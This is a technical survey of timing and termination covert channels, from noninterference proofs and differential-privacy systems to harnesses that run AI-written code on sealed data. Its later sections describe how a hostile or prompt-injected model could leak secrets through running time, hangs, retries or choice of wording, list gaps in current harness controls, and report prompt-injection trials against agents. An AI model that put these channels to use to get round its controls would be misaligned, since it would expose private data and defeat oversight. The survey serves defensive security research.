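Devriese and Piessens' main rule avoids this by running the public copy to the end before starting the secret one. Kashyap and colleagues proved that the rule gives more protection than its inventors had claimed. The original proof measured time in program steps, but the result also holds for an observer with a real clock, because the public copy finishes before any secret code can change the cache or use up memory. The drawback is that the secret copy never runs if the public copy doesn't finish.

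Kashyap and colleagues also found a mistake in the original claim. The claim covered all levels of secrecy, including pairs where neither may see the other's data, such as salaries and medical records. The rule has to run one copy before the other. If the medical copy runs first, the salary copy's starting time reveals how long the medical copy took.

Fixed turns prevent this leak. Each copy keeps its turns even after it finishes, and the processor then sits idle during those turns. Every copy makes progress, and none can affect how many steps another completes. But the copies now share the cache and memory while they run, so an observer with a real clock may still learn something. Kashyap and colleagues combined the two rules in a schedule that runs lower levels first and gives fixed turns only to levels that may not see each other's data. This schedule has the strongest guarantee of those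 they compared, but a public copy that never finishes can still block the secret ones.

The company may want to publish a result that depends on secrets, such as the total wage bill. Kashyap and colleagues expect their method to allow this, but releasing the value would also reveal how long the calculation took and whether it finished.

### Putting secret work in its own thread

The Haskell library LIO runs a program only once. It gives the running code a label that rises whenever the code reads something more secret, and checks the label before the code outputs anything. This check can be too strict. *Addressing Covert Termination and Timing Channels in Concurrent Information Flow Systems* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) describes an app that sends one message to several users by adding it to each inbox. Once the app has read the first inbox, LIO stops it from writing to the second,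 because it might be passing on the first user's data.

One remedy is to do the secret work in a separate block, throw away its result and restore the old label afterwards. But the program has to wait for the block to finish. If the block never finishes for certain secrets, the program never sends its next public message, and the missing message leaks information about the secret. A program with many threads can leak one bit through each.

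Stefan and colleagues replaced the block with two operations. `lFork` starts the secret work in a new thread and immediately gives the caller a sealed placeholder for the result. `lWait` raises the caller's label to the level of the secret, then waits for the result. The payroll program could start a thread for each employee and print "employee 37 started" without delay, but it couldn't print "employee 37 done", because learning that the thread had finished would raise its label and bar it from sending public messages.

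They proved that this design satisfies progress-sensitive noninterference, which they call termination-sensitive. The design also prevents programs from leaking secrets through the order in which threads act, at least for the language's own operations. They rely on predictive mitigation against observers with their own clocks.

The proof doesn't cover everything that threads share. Besides the leak through lazy evaluation, *Securing concurrent programs with dynamic information-flow control* (Buiras, 2014) describes one through the processor's cache. If a secret thread pushes a public thread's data out of the cache, the public thread runs more slowly and may lose a race to another thread. This can happen because the runtime gives each thread a fixed amount of time per turn, so a slower thread gets less done.

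Buiras and his co-authors changed the Haskell runtime to end each thread's turn after a fixed number of instructions. Slower memory then makes a turn last longer but doesn't change how much the thread does in it, so the same thread always wins the race. They showed that this prevents these cache attacks on a single processor. They also wrote a library version that needs no change to the runtime and lets threads run in parallel. It makes each thread give up its turn after every LIO operation.

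### Taking away the clock

Lipner (1975), replying to Lampson, suggested giving each program access only to a virtual time that depends on its own activities. A program that measured how long something took would get a count of the work it had done itself. In the garbage collection example, the public code would get the same reading for `wait` whether or not the collector had run, as long as the collector's work didn't count toward that time.

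Lipner doubted that this would be enough because users also have a sense of time from outside the system, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* explain. He also expected that closing covert channels would carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds*, applied a similar idea to cloud computing. Their system makes every job deterministic, so the job's results depend only on its explicit inputs, even if it uses many threads. A thread that counts upwards can't act as a clock, because it always reaches the same number at the same point in the program. A customer's job therefore can't measure what other customers are doing, although someone outside the cloud can still time the whole job.

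In *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, Wu and Ford (2015) addressed observers both inside and outside the virtual machine. They changed the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, so that the operating system inside sees an artificial, deterministic time. A mitigator paces the machine's output, which limits how much an outside observer can learn. Their prototype was the first to do this for complete operating systems such as Linux, with programs in any language. The performance overhead varied with the workload.

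After the Spectre attacks became public in January 2018, browser makers tried a less demanding defence. They rounded the times web pages could read and temporarily switched off shared memory, which lets threads build a clock from a counter. But a page can still measure times much shorter than the rounded clock's tick. Suppose the clock ticks every 100 microseconds and one pass through a simple loop takes 0.1 microseconds. A script starts an operation just after a tick, and when the operation ends, it counts loop passes until the next tick. If it counts 400 passes, 40 microseconds were left, so the operation took 60 microseconds.

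Fuzzy time adds random delays, but an observer can average them out, as described earlier. The right amount of noise also varies between programs. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, one setting reduced the attacker's success rate, again with three guesses, from 56.5% to 17% for a program that analyses networks, but the rate for Chrome was still 41.5%. They also tested Tor Browser, which people use to hide their browsing, with fuzzy time and predictive mitigation together. For the most exposed 5% of websites, the attacker succeeded at least 46% of the time.

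### Why browser makers stopped relying on the language

JavaScript gives a web page no way to read an arbitrary memory address, and the browser checks that every array access stays inside the array. Browser makers long relied on such checks to keep pages from different sites apart, even when the pages shared a process and therefore its memory.

Spectre gets around these checks by exploiting how processors save time. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and works ahead, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. If a script tries to read past the end of an array, the processor may therefore read that memory before the check fails. The script never receives the value, but if the discarded work used it to choose another address, the processor has loaded data from that address into the cache. The script can then work out the value by timing its own memory accesses.

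In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Google researchers McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues concluded that untrusted code could use this method to read all the memory in its process, even where the programming language forbade it. They had worked on defences for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and knew of no software defence that covered every variant. Coarser clocks could slow the attacks but not rule them out. Chrome therefore came to rely on running different sites in separate processes, so that the memory a malicious page can read holds no other site's data.

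A sealed container that exists only in the language has the same weakness. The contractor's pure function can't read a clock, so it can't complete the attack alone, but other untrusted code in the same process may have a clock and could try to read the salary without opening the seal. Running such code in a separate process from the salaries prevents this, but it doesn't hide how long the payroll function takes or stop processes from affecting each other through the cache.

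### Keeping programs apart inside the processor

Processes that take turns on a processor leave traces in its cache. Kashyap and colleagues mention an early defence in which a secure system for VAX computers emptied the cache whenever it switched from one program to another at a lower level of secrecy.

Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, tested newer defences on seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. The defences were dividing the cache between programs, switching programs after a fixed number of instructions, and sending a server's replies at predetermined times. In 2,000 hours of measurements on several kinds of processor, they studied a leak through the cache and a remote timing attack on OpenSSL. The defences were very effective on older processors. Newer processors report events such as completed instructions less precisely, which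 weakened the defences and created new channels.

In *Time Protection: The Missing OS Abstraction* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued that an operating system should separate programs' timing just as it separates their memory, and built this into seL4. The system divides large shared caches so that each program's data always goes into its own part. Smaller caches and the records the processor uses to predict branches are too closely tied to the core to divide, so the system resets them when it switches programs. Each group of programs also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because otherwise one group could learn from the cache which parts of the kernel another had used.

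Resetting a cache can itself leak information. If a program has changed a lot of data, the processor takes longer to write it back to main memory, and the next program starts later. The system therefore delays every switch between programs until a fixed time has passed, just as the payroll company holds results until a deadline.

Time protection works only if the processor offers a way to divide or reset everything that programs can affect. Ge and colleagues found that existing processors didn't always do so, and called for chip makers to guarantee it. The design also doesn't prevent programs on different cores from slowing each other down by competing for access to memory. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gives a computer-checked proof that time protection can work. The proof is for a general model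 of an operating system, so it doesn't establish that seL4's own code is free of timing leaks.

Protecting the cache or memory doesn't hide a program's total running time. Wei and colleagues simulated a computer running a program that analyses a map of American roads from a secret starting point. On ordinary hardware, the starting point was among the attacker's first three guesses 67.8% of the time. This rose to 72.9% with a cache that randomised where it stored data. It rose to 95.4% with a memory system that hid which addresses the program used, possibly because steadier memory traffic made the running times more regular.

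A hardware design called *Øzone* combines separation with a fixed running time. Secret code gets a whole processor core for a fixed number of cycles, and nothing can interrupt it. The core always starts in the same known state, and the code can use only memory that the system has preloaded into cache lines reserved for it. In tests on routines that earlier timing attacks had targeted, the design eliminated the timing leaks with little loss of speed. The contractor's function might fit these limits if it only adds up a few tax brackets, but a program that needs more memory or an unpredictable amount of time would not.

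## What happened when systems ran strangers' code on private data?

Since 2009, researchers have built several systems that run outsiders' code on records the outsiders may not see. For example, a film service could let academics study its customers' ratings without handing over the ratings. An AI agent that writes code for data it may not read is in much the same position as those academics, so these systems are the closest tested precedent for running AI-written code on private data. Most of them add noise to the result and release it to whoever wrote the code, whereas the payroll company seals it.

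### Adding noise to the answer

Suppose the payroll company lets the contractor ask how many of its 500 employees earn more than 100,000. If the contractor already knows every salary but one, an exact count reveals which side of 100,000 the last one falls on. Differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. A program q is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases b and b′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

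Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[q(b′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, changing one employee's record makes any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The noise required depends on the most that one record can change the true answer, called the query's sensitivity. One record changes the count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of about 1/0.1 = 10 is enough. The values of ε add up over repeated queries, so the data's owner sets a limit on the total, called the privacy budget, and refuses further queries once the total reaches that limit.

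The definition of differential privacy compares only the answers to queries. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) describes a query that always returns zero but takes an hour if a particular person has watched adult films and under a second otherwise. The answer satisfies the definition, but anyone who times the query learns for certain whether that person has watched them. Slowing such a channel down, as the Orange Book allowed, doesn't help, because learning even one bit about one person with certainty violates the privacy guarantee.

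### Three leaks in PINQ and Airavat

PINQ (2009) and Airavat (2010) were the first systems to apply differential privacy to queries that outsiders wrote as code. In *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (2021), Boenisch, Munz and colleagues describe both as mainly academic tools and point out that they gave an attacker a full programming language to work with. In both systems, a small piece of the outsider's code, which Haeberlen and colleagues call a microquery, runs on each record separately. Other code combines the results and adds noise.

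Haeberlen and colleagues assumed a remote attacker who had no other program on the machine and could not measure its power use. They found three kinds of leak that such an attacker could exploit by seeing only the answer, when it arrived, and whether the system accepted the query or refused it for lack of budget.

The first uses time. In the payroll setting, their example looks like this:

```
noisy sum, for each record r, of
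    if r is the target and r.salary > 100000 then pause for 1 second
    return 0
```

Stopping slow microqueries early doesn't prevent every leak. The code can instead take two milliseconds on every record except the target's, where it stops at once. It can also fill memory so that the garbage collector delays the code that runs next.

The second leak uses shared state. The microquery sets a global variable when it finds the target, and returns 1 for that record and every later one. If the target is 37th of 500 employees, the total is 464 instead of 0. The system adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1, so the difference is obvious.

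The third uses the privacy budget. When the microquery finds the target, it runs another query that spends some of the budget, and the attacker then checks how much is left.

Haeberlen and colleagues wrote a program for each leak and confirmed that all three worked in PINQ. PINQ's designers had foreseen the problem and warned people not to use it on real data. They had left a place for a component that would clean up submitted code, but hadn't supplied one. Airavat calculated how much of the privacy budget each query would use before running it, which ruled out the budget leak. It also stopped any query that tried to change a shared variable and reported it as "not differentially private". But a hostile query could be written to trigger that message only when it found its target, so the message would reveal that the target was in the data. Airavat's designers knew about the timing leak and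 considered it too slow to matter. Haeberlen and colleagues thought leaving it open might be acceptable if users were merely careless, but not if they were malicious.

### A deadline for every record

Haeberlen and colleagues then built Fuzz to prevent all three leaks. Its query language has no global variables, and its type checker calculates a query's privacy loss before the query runs. To deal with timing, Fuzz gives each microquery the fixed deadline described earlier and a default value that the outsider supplies in advance. The total time then depends only on the number of records, which Fuzz treats as public, and on values that already contain noise.

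Unlike the payroll company, Fuzz doesn't have to seal the default, because the default goes into a noisy total. The default is within the range of values the microquery could have returned, so one person's record still can't move the total by more than the noise is designed to hide. The deadline must apply to each record separately, because stopping the whole query would let one record change the entire result.

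Fuzz also has to free each microquery's memory on time. It gives each microquery a separate area of memory, never runs the garbage collector while the microquery is running, and discards the whole area afterwards. If a microquery tries to allocate more memory than its area holds, Fuzz treats it as having run over time.

To test this, Haeberlen and colleagues wrote five hostile queries and ran each on two databases, one with the target's record and one without.

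| What the hostile query does on finding the target | Ordinary runtime: target present / absent | Fuzz: both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a lot of memory | 1.961 s / 0.317 s | 1.101 s |
| Creates garbage | 1.567 s / 0.318 s | 1.101 s |
| Pauses (web log) | 1.621 s / 0.318 s | 1.101 s |
| Stops early | 26.378 s / 26.384 s | 1.101 s |
| Pauses if income is high (census) | 2.168 s / 0.897 s | 2.404 s |

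Under Fuzz, the two cases differed by less than a microsecond, too little for the researchers to measure reliably even on the machine itself. But Fuzz took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long as the unprotected runtime to run three ordinary queries on 10,000 made-up records, mostly because of waiting and padding. The slowest query, which sorted points into three clusters, took 12.7 seconds. Fuzz allowed each cluster enough time for the whole database because it couldn't detect that the clusters together held only the original records.

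These measurements show that Fuzz stopped five particular attacks. A sixth kind got through. Fuzz fixes the time for each microquery but not for adding up the results. Its designers expected the adding-up time to depend only on the number of records, but multiplying by zero, for example, can be noticeably quicker than multiplying by another number. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) reports that Andrysco and others used such differences in arithmetic to leak information from differentially private systems, including Fuzz.

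### Running whole programs unmodified

Fuzz requires outsiders to write their programs in its own small language. In *GUPT* (2012), Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues described a system that accepts any existing program that can run on part of a dataset. Its protections depend on trusting the data's owner and the company that hosts the system, but not any part of the outsider's program.

It divides n records at random into about n^0.4 blocks and runs the program separately on each. It then forces every result into a range fixed in advance, averages the results and adds noise. With B blocks, the average size of the noise is

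(highest allowed result − lowest allowed result) / (B × ε).

Suppose the payroll company uses GUPT to publish its average salary, with an allowed range of 0 to 200,000 and ε = 1. GUPT splits the 500 employees' records into 12 blocks, so the noise averages about 16,700, which is too much for most purposes. With a million employees, there would be 251 blocks and the noise would average about 800. GUPT can also choose a different block size. For a simple average, blocks of one record are best, and reduce the noise for 500 employees to 400. More complicated programs need larger blocks to produce sensible results.

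GUPT sets the same kind of deadline for each block, measured in processor cycles, and substitutes a constant from the allowed range if the program overruns. A record normally belongs to only one block, so a hostile program that pauses when it sees that record can change only that block's result. The program can't use the network or communicate with its runs on other blocks, and GUPT empties the program's working folder when it finishes.

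The sandbox that enforces this isolation slowed a clustering program by only 1.26%, not counting time spent waiting for the cycle limit. GUPT had a larger effect on accuracy. A program that predicts which chemical compounds cause cancer was right 94% of the time on the full dataset but only 75% to 80% of the time under GUPT. Noise caused only part of this loss, since the program was right just 82% of the time when it ran on a single block without noise.

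Mohan and colleagues say that GUPT isn't vulnerable to any of the three leaks. They base the timing claim on GUPT's design and a proof that its noisy average is differentially private. Their experiments measured accuracy, speed and use of the privacy budget, but didn't include hostile programs like those used to test Fuzz. The proof doesn't show that running for a fixed number of cycles looks the same from outside on a real machine.

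### When the machine belongs to a stranger too

Noise is no use for the payroll function's main job, because take-home pay has to be exact. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) covers tasks like this, where the result goes back to the person who supplied the data, including spam filtering, health reports and translation. The user trusts neither the code nor the computer it runs on, and the two may work together. For example, the code could signal to the operating system through the size of its output or the pattern of its requests to read files.

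Ryoan runs the code inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the operating system can't read it. A sandbox inside the enclave checks the code before loading it. Once the user's data arrives, the sandbox stops the code from calling the operating system, so any files the code needs must already be in the enclave's memory. Ryoan pads or cuts every output to a length calculated from the input's length, so someone who sees only encrypted messages can't learn more from the output's size than from the input's.

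The code also sees each piece of data only once. After each request, Ryoan returns the code to the state it was in before the data arrived, so the code can't collect secrets from several requests and leak them gradually. To do this, Ryoan saves a copy of the code's memory after start-up and restores whatever has changed, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. Restarting the code each time would be slow. The virus scanner that Hunt and colleagues tested took about 25 seconds to start but only an eighth of a second to check an email.

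Hunt and colleagues left running time and hardware leaks out of Ryoan's threat model. They describe how a fixed processing time would work but left implementing it for later. Handling each request only once limits the leak. If the code can finish at one of eight predetermined times, it reveals at most 3 bits per request. But if a user submits the same data repeatedly and the code has access to random numbers, the code can pick a different bit to leak each time and eventually reveal all the data.

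Ryoan added 27% to 419% to the running time compared with ordinary Linux. The slowdown was smallest for image recognition, where each request needs a lot of computing, and largest for health analysis, where each request took about a millisecond. Part of the slowdown is an estimate, because processors with the features Ryoan needs weren't yet on sale and the researchers simulated the delays.

| | Fuzz | GUPT | Ryoan |
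|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be hostile | The author of the query, across a network | The author of the program | The author of the code and the owner of the machine |
| What the outsider receives | A noisy answer | A noisy answer | Nothing; the result goes to the user |
| Control of running time | Fixed for each record | Fixed for each block | One chance to leak per request |
| Main measured cost | 2.5 to 6.8 times the running time | Accuracy down from 94% to 75–80% in one test | 27% to 419% more running time |
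| Evidence about timing | Tests with five hostile queries | Argument from the design | None; outside the threat model |

### When the noise itself takes time

Fuzz and GUPT treat the outsider's code as the source of leaks, but Jin and colleagues found a timing leak in the trusted code that draws the noise. The noise must stay secret because anyone who knows it can subtract it and recover the exact answer.

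One common way to draw noise is to toss a biased coin until it lands heads and use the number of tosses as the size of the noise. Larger noise then takes longer to draw. If an observer sees the answer 20 and can tell from the time that the size of the noise was 9, the true value must be 11 or 29. Jin and colleagues examined two pieces of software designed to avoid a different flaw, caused by the way computers round numbers. One tossed coins, and the other, a library from Google, searched for a value by repeatedly dividing up the range. In both, the average drawing time rose in a straight line with the size of the noise, over at least ten million draws each. Jin and colleagues told the maintainers before publishing.

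They also tested whether the leak could expose a person in a set of German credit records. The observer saw a noisy total, timed the query and guessed whether one person's entry was 5,000 or 0. The guess was right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% of the time at weaker privacy settings (up to ε = 10).

These rates are weaker evidence than they look, because an observer without a clock can pick whichever of the two possible totals is closer to the published answer. With this type of noise, that guess is right with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2)/2, which is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10, so the clock seems to have added little in this test. The straight-line relationship is better evidence, because it shows that time carries information about a value that must stay secret for the privacy proof to hold.

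The leak was hard to exploit in other ways too. The timing differences were only microseconds long, and Jin and colleagues measured them on a processor core with nothing else running. They expected the method to work less well when a program draws many noise values at once, as in training a machine-learning model. One defence, padding every draw to 41 microseconds, made the query about 10.5% slower. Another is to draw the noise in advance, when nobody is timing the software.

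### Counting time as part of the answer

A fixed running time reveals nothing about the data, but differential privacy requires only that no one person's record make much difference to what an observer sees. Haeberlen and colleagues had suggested adding a random delay, just as noise is added to the answer, but chose fixed times for Fuzz. In *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, Ratliff and Vadhan (2024) worked out how much delay is needed and what privacy it guarantees.

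They build on a definition by Ben Dov, David, Naor and Tzalik that treats the answer Y and the running time T as a single result. For databases that differ in one record,

Pr[(Y, T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[(Y′, T′) ∈ S] + δ,

where S is now a set of pairs, each an answer and a time, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is above zero, a program can satisfy this and still, with probability δ, give a special answer and encode the whole database in its running time. Ratliff and Vadhan therefore also define a stricter version, in which the time must stay private whatever the answer turns out to be.

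Their method needs a limit t on how much one record can change the running time. The program finishes its work, then waits for a random time centred on μ before releasing the answer. With their choice of delay,

δ = 2e^(−ε(μ − t)/t).

If one employee's record can change the running time by at most 1 millisecond, adding a random delay centred on 15.5 milliseconds gives ε = 1 and a δ of about one in a million. The δ isn't zero because a program can add time but can't remove it, so in rare cases the delay is so short that the total time would have been impossible with a database that differed only in that record.

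An observer can average out random delays by repeating a query, but here each repetition uses up some of the privacy budget. To allow 100 queries with a total ε of 1 for timing, the company must give each query an ε of 0.01, which raises the typical delay to about 1.45 seconds.

A hostile author can defeat this method if nothing enforces the limit t, because the code can pause for an hour on one record. Adding a deadline for each record, as in Fuzz, would enforce a limit. Haeberlen and colleagues listed this combination of delay and deadlines as an option but didn't build it. Unlike Fuzz alone, it could also hide how many records there are. But the number of records then has no fixed maximum, and Ratliff and Vadhan proved that in that case their method covers only programs whose running time grows at most in proportion to the number of records. This excludes ordinary sorting, which many programs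 use to find a median.

Another open question was whether programs could achieve δ = 0. They can if everyone knows the maximum number of records, by padding every run to the longest possible time. If there is no maximum, they must occasionally give a useless answer. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) recounts that Ben Dov and colleagues had shown the chance of such an answer stays above some constant however large the database is. Ratliff and Vadhan (2025) explain in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* that some chance of a useless answer is unavoidable because, with δ = 0, anything that can happen with one database must be possible with every other. A program that stops quickly on an empty database must therefore occasionally stop just as quickly on a million records, and give an answer suited to the empty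 one.

How often this has to happen depends on the machine. If the program's only source of randomness is coin tosses, as Ben Dov and colleagues assumed, or if it isn't given the number of records, the chance can be small but can't shrink towards zero as the database grows. If it is given the number of records, n, and can draw a large random number in one step, the chance can fall as fast as 1/n^c for any fixed c. The new method makes a rough, private estimate of the number of records, drops any records beyond that estimate and runs a padded program on the rest.

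*MammothDP* (2026), a design for training decision trees on trusted hardware, applies the 2024 definition to a larger task. It pads the input to a length estimated with differential privacy, and includes a proof that this makes the running time private too. Like both of Ratliff and Vadhan's papers, it relies on an idealised computer. In the 2024 and 2025 papers, every instruction takes one unit of time, so the proofs don't cover timing differences from caches or variable-speed arithmetic, the kind that Andrysco and others used against Fuzz. Ratliff and Vadhan added their method to OpenDP, a library for differential privacy, but only as a demonstration, with no guarantee against an observer with a real clock. They think the method could work on real machines, because it needs only an upper limit on how much time one person's record can add, not an exact prediction of the program's running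 time.

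## What do present systems guarantee when an AI writes the code?

People wrote the untrusted code for Fuzz, GUPT and Ryoan. Several research groups have since built systems in which a language model writes programs for data it isn't supposed to read. The model works through an agent harness, the software that runs its code and returns the results to it. Suppose the payroll company replaces its contractor with an agent of this kind, and the model runs on another company's servers. Each step of the work then goes like this:

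1. The model reads the request, such as "work out everyone's take-home pay", and writes a program.
2. The harness checks the program, often with a compiler. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.
3. The harness runs the accepted program on the salaries.
4. The model receives whatever part of the result the harness lets it see, and uses that to write the next program.

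The model therefore both writes the code and observes its runs. It might misuse that position because of a fault in its training or a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page the model reads.

A language model has no clock of its own, so it can time a run only if the harness reports the time or lets the code read a clock. But the company that hosts the model can measure the time between sending a program and getting the result back. Noticing that a result never came, or that the harness reported a timeout, doesn't require a clock.

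### Tests that looked for secrets in the text

Odersky and colleagues built the sealed container described at the start of this report into a harness called TACIT. They trust the compiler, the harness's own library, the software that runs the code and any local model allowed to read sealed data. They don't trust the hosted model, which they assume may be cooperating fully with an attacker.

When a program prints a sealed value, the hosted model gets a row of asterisks while the user's screen shows the contents. If the task involves understanding text, such as summarising a confidential report, the program can pass the sealed report to the local model and get back a sealed summary. The program can also seal errors, including out-of-memory errors.

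To test the harness, the researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of secret keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have the authority to see them. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the data sealed and once with it unsealed.

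| Model | Trials with a secret in the output, data sealed | Trials with a secret in the output, data not sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 |

The agents could still do useful work with sealed data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.2% on the ordinary tasks and MiniMax M2.5 scored 90%. The 131 trials without a leak are, on their own, compatible with a leak rate of up to about 2%. The compiler is a better reason for confidence, because it applies the same rules to every program, whichever model wrote it.

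These trials provide no evidence about timing. In these trials, a leak meant that secret text appeared in the agent's output, so a program that printed nothing and ran a second longer for some secrets would have passed. The paper excludes timing and termination from its claims.

A test for timing leaks would have to run the same program on two different secrets and compare when the results arrived, as the designers of Fuzz did with their hostile queries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents can do, argues that evaluations should examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour. By that standard, a harness can score perfectly in trials like these and still have a known gap.

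### A proof that ignores whether programs finish

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a theorem about agents and introduces LLMbda, a small programming language with commands for messaging a model, starting a separate conversation and running code that the model writes. Every value can have a label that marks it as secret, untrusted or both, and anything the program computes from it gets the same label.

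A model's replies are partly random, so the same program can give different results when run twice on the same data. The theorem therefore compares probabilities. Roughly, changing the secrets must not change how likely each public result is. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during the run. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a proof assistant. Their agents run on the same software that the theorems describe, so nobody has to trust a separate translation of the theory into working code.

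The theorem is termination-insensitive, so it doesn't cover leaks through hanging or running time. Garby and colleagues note that most information-flow systems are designed to tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, but that these bits can add up to the whole secret if code outside the tracked part of a harness can rerun a program without limit.

Agents retry constantly, but only some retries can leak a secret. If the compiler rejects a program, the program never runs. The compiler reads only the program's text, so its error messages can't depend on a salary the model hasn't seen, however many attempts the model needs. An attempt can leak information when the program runs on the secret and the model can see whether it succeeded, failed or timed out. A harness that counts both kinds of attempt toward a single limit restricts the leak, but it also uses up attempts on harmless compile errors.

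### What other harnesses leave out

Like TACIT, several other recent systems protect data from agents in ways that depend on a clear list of what counts as an effect. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a harness built in Haskell. A developer states in a program's type what an agent may do, such as read files only in one folder, and the compiler rejects generated code that doesn't fit the type.

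Zhou and colleagues proved that any property Haskell's types enforce in ordinary programs also holds when the programs call agents, as long as the compiler checks the generated code first. In the proof, a property is a statement about the sequence of tool calls (actions such as sending a message) a program makes. Two programs that make the same calls therefore count as behaving identically, even if one takes an hour longer or hangs after the last call.

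They suggest that more advanced type systems could add limits on resources and guarantees that programs finish. The proof's definition of behaviour would first have to cover running time as well as tool calls. Even then, a time limit wouldn't be enough to hide a secret, because a function limited to one second can still take a millisecond for low salaries and half a second for high ones. A guarantee that every program finishes would be more useful, since it would rule out leaks through hanging.

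*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, protects an agent's long-term memory from planted instructions. It keeps untrusted text away from the main model until a user or a checking program confirms the exact words. Its theorem shows that an agent behaves the same in two runs with different hidden text if both runs have the same confirmation screens and decisions, follow the same schedule and cover the same period. The theorem therefore assumes that these aspects of timing are equal. It is about whether bad data can steer an agent, and it would not prevent an agent from revealing a salary through its running time.

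Ordinary shell commands are harder to check in advance, because one short command can start many programs. Flowsh, the shell presented in *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts while it runs. If the command has read a confidential file, Flowsh treats its output and any files it changes as confidential too. Flowsh keeps file changes in a temporary layer until they pass a check, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the machine.

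This catches some subtle leaks. For example, Flowsh treats an attempt to create or rename a file as reading the folder, because success or failure can reveal whether a file with that name exists. But it tracks information only through files and network traffic, so it doesn't track what running time reveals. Kim and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't see the messages between the agent and the model, so their tests don't treat the hosted model's owner as an observer.

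*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to TACIT and shares most of its authors. It lets a running program request a missing piece of code from a model, and that code can request more. The compiler checks each piece before it runs. The type system does not stop a chain of requests from going on forever, so the user sets limits on how deep the chain can go, how often the model may retry and how long a task may take. The paper acknowledges that a limit set too low can abort a legitimate long task.

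Such limits protect the company's budget and keep its machines available, but they don't hide secrets. A timeout can even make a leak easier to read, because the harness may report in plain text that the run timed out. Otherwise, the observer would have to decide how long to wait before treating the run as hung.

LACUNA's other addition to TACIT makes accidental timing leaks more likely. In TACIT, the hosted model does not see the sealed data when it writes the function to process it. In LACUNA, a trusted local model can read the sealed data and write code to suit it. This model may take longer over a complicated contract than a simple one, and it has to try again if the compiler rejects its code, so the total time can depend on the contract even if both models are honest. The compiler's error messages are also no longer safe to show the hosted model, because the code they describe may contain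 confidential text.

*AgenticOS* gives the fullest list of these leaks, but it is a design without experiments. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which an agent requests a specific task, such as fetching one document, instead of having general access to files and networks. They name four ways an agent could still send information: the time between its requests, the length of its outputs, its decision to make a request at all, and its choice between several acceptable wordings. They say covert channels can't be completely eliminated, and propose sending requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to standard sizes and limiting the rate of requests.

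A model can leak secrets through its choice of wording, even if its output is sent at a fixed time. If it can write a public summary in 16 equally good ways, its choice can carry 4 bits. The design addresses this by using fixed templates for very sensitive data. It also lists functions that give an agent the time and its remaining resource allowance. To hide running times, a system could withhold both from code that handles secrets.

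| System | What its authors proved or tested | Time, termination and storage limits |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Tested whether secret text appears in the output | Conceded: timing and termination are excluded. Running out of memory becomes a failure that the program can seal |
| LLMbda | Proved noninterference for every program in its language | Conceded: the theorem ignores termination |
| ELBA, the Haskell harness | Proved that type-based rules about tool calls still hold with agents | Outside the definition of behaviour. Limits and guaranteed termination are proposed extensions |
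| LACUNA | Tested the compiler's checks and resistance to prompt injection | Conceded: the user must set limits on time, memory and retries |
| Flowsh | Tested control of files and network requests | Outside the two kinds of channel it tracks |
| PerMIT | Proved that hidden text can't steer an agent unnoticed | The theorem compares runs with the same schedule and period |
| AgenticOS | Neither; it is a design | Proposed: fixed time windows, padded outputs and rate limits |

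### One bit per run from a hostile author

Bay and Askarov described a consensus that termination-insensitive noninterference suits trusted code but not untrusted code. Agent systems don't fit that division well. The designers of TACIT and LACUNA assume that the hosted model may be hostile, and LLMbda's theorem applies to any code a model could write, yet none of the three covers leaks through termination.

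Leaking only a single bit is also less reassuring when an agent can keep writing programs. The best-known limit on such leaks, from 2008, covers one run of one program, but an agent can submit a different program at every step, using what it learned from the last. The LLMbda team, which includes David Sands, a co-author of the 2008 paper, is clearly aware of this problem, and its warning about retries refers to it.

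The weaker property is good enough for some purposes. LLMbda's labels also stop untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. If an attacker's web page can affect only whether the agent finishes, the attacker can't make the agent send money but can waste the user's time, which web pages can already do in other ways. The same gap is more serious for secrecy, because whether the agent finishes can reveal something the user wanted to hide.

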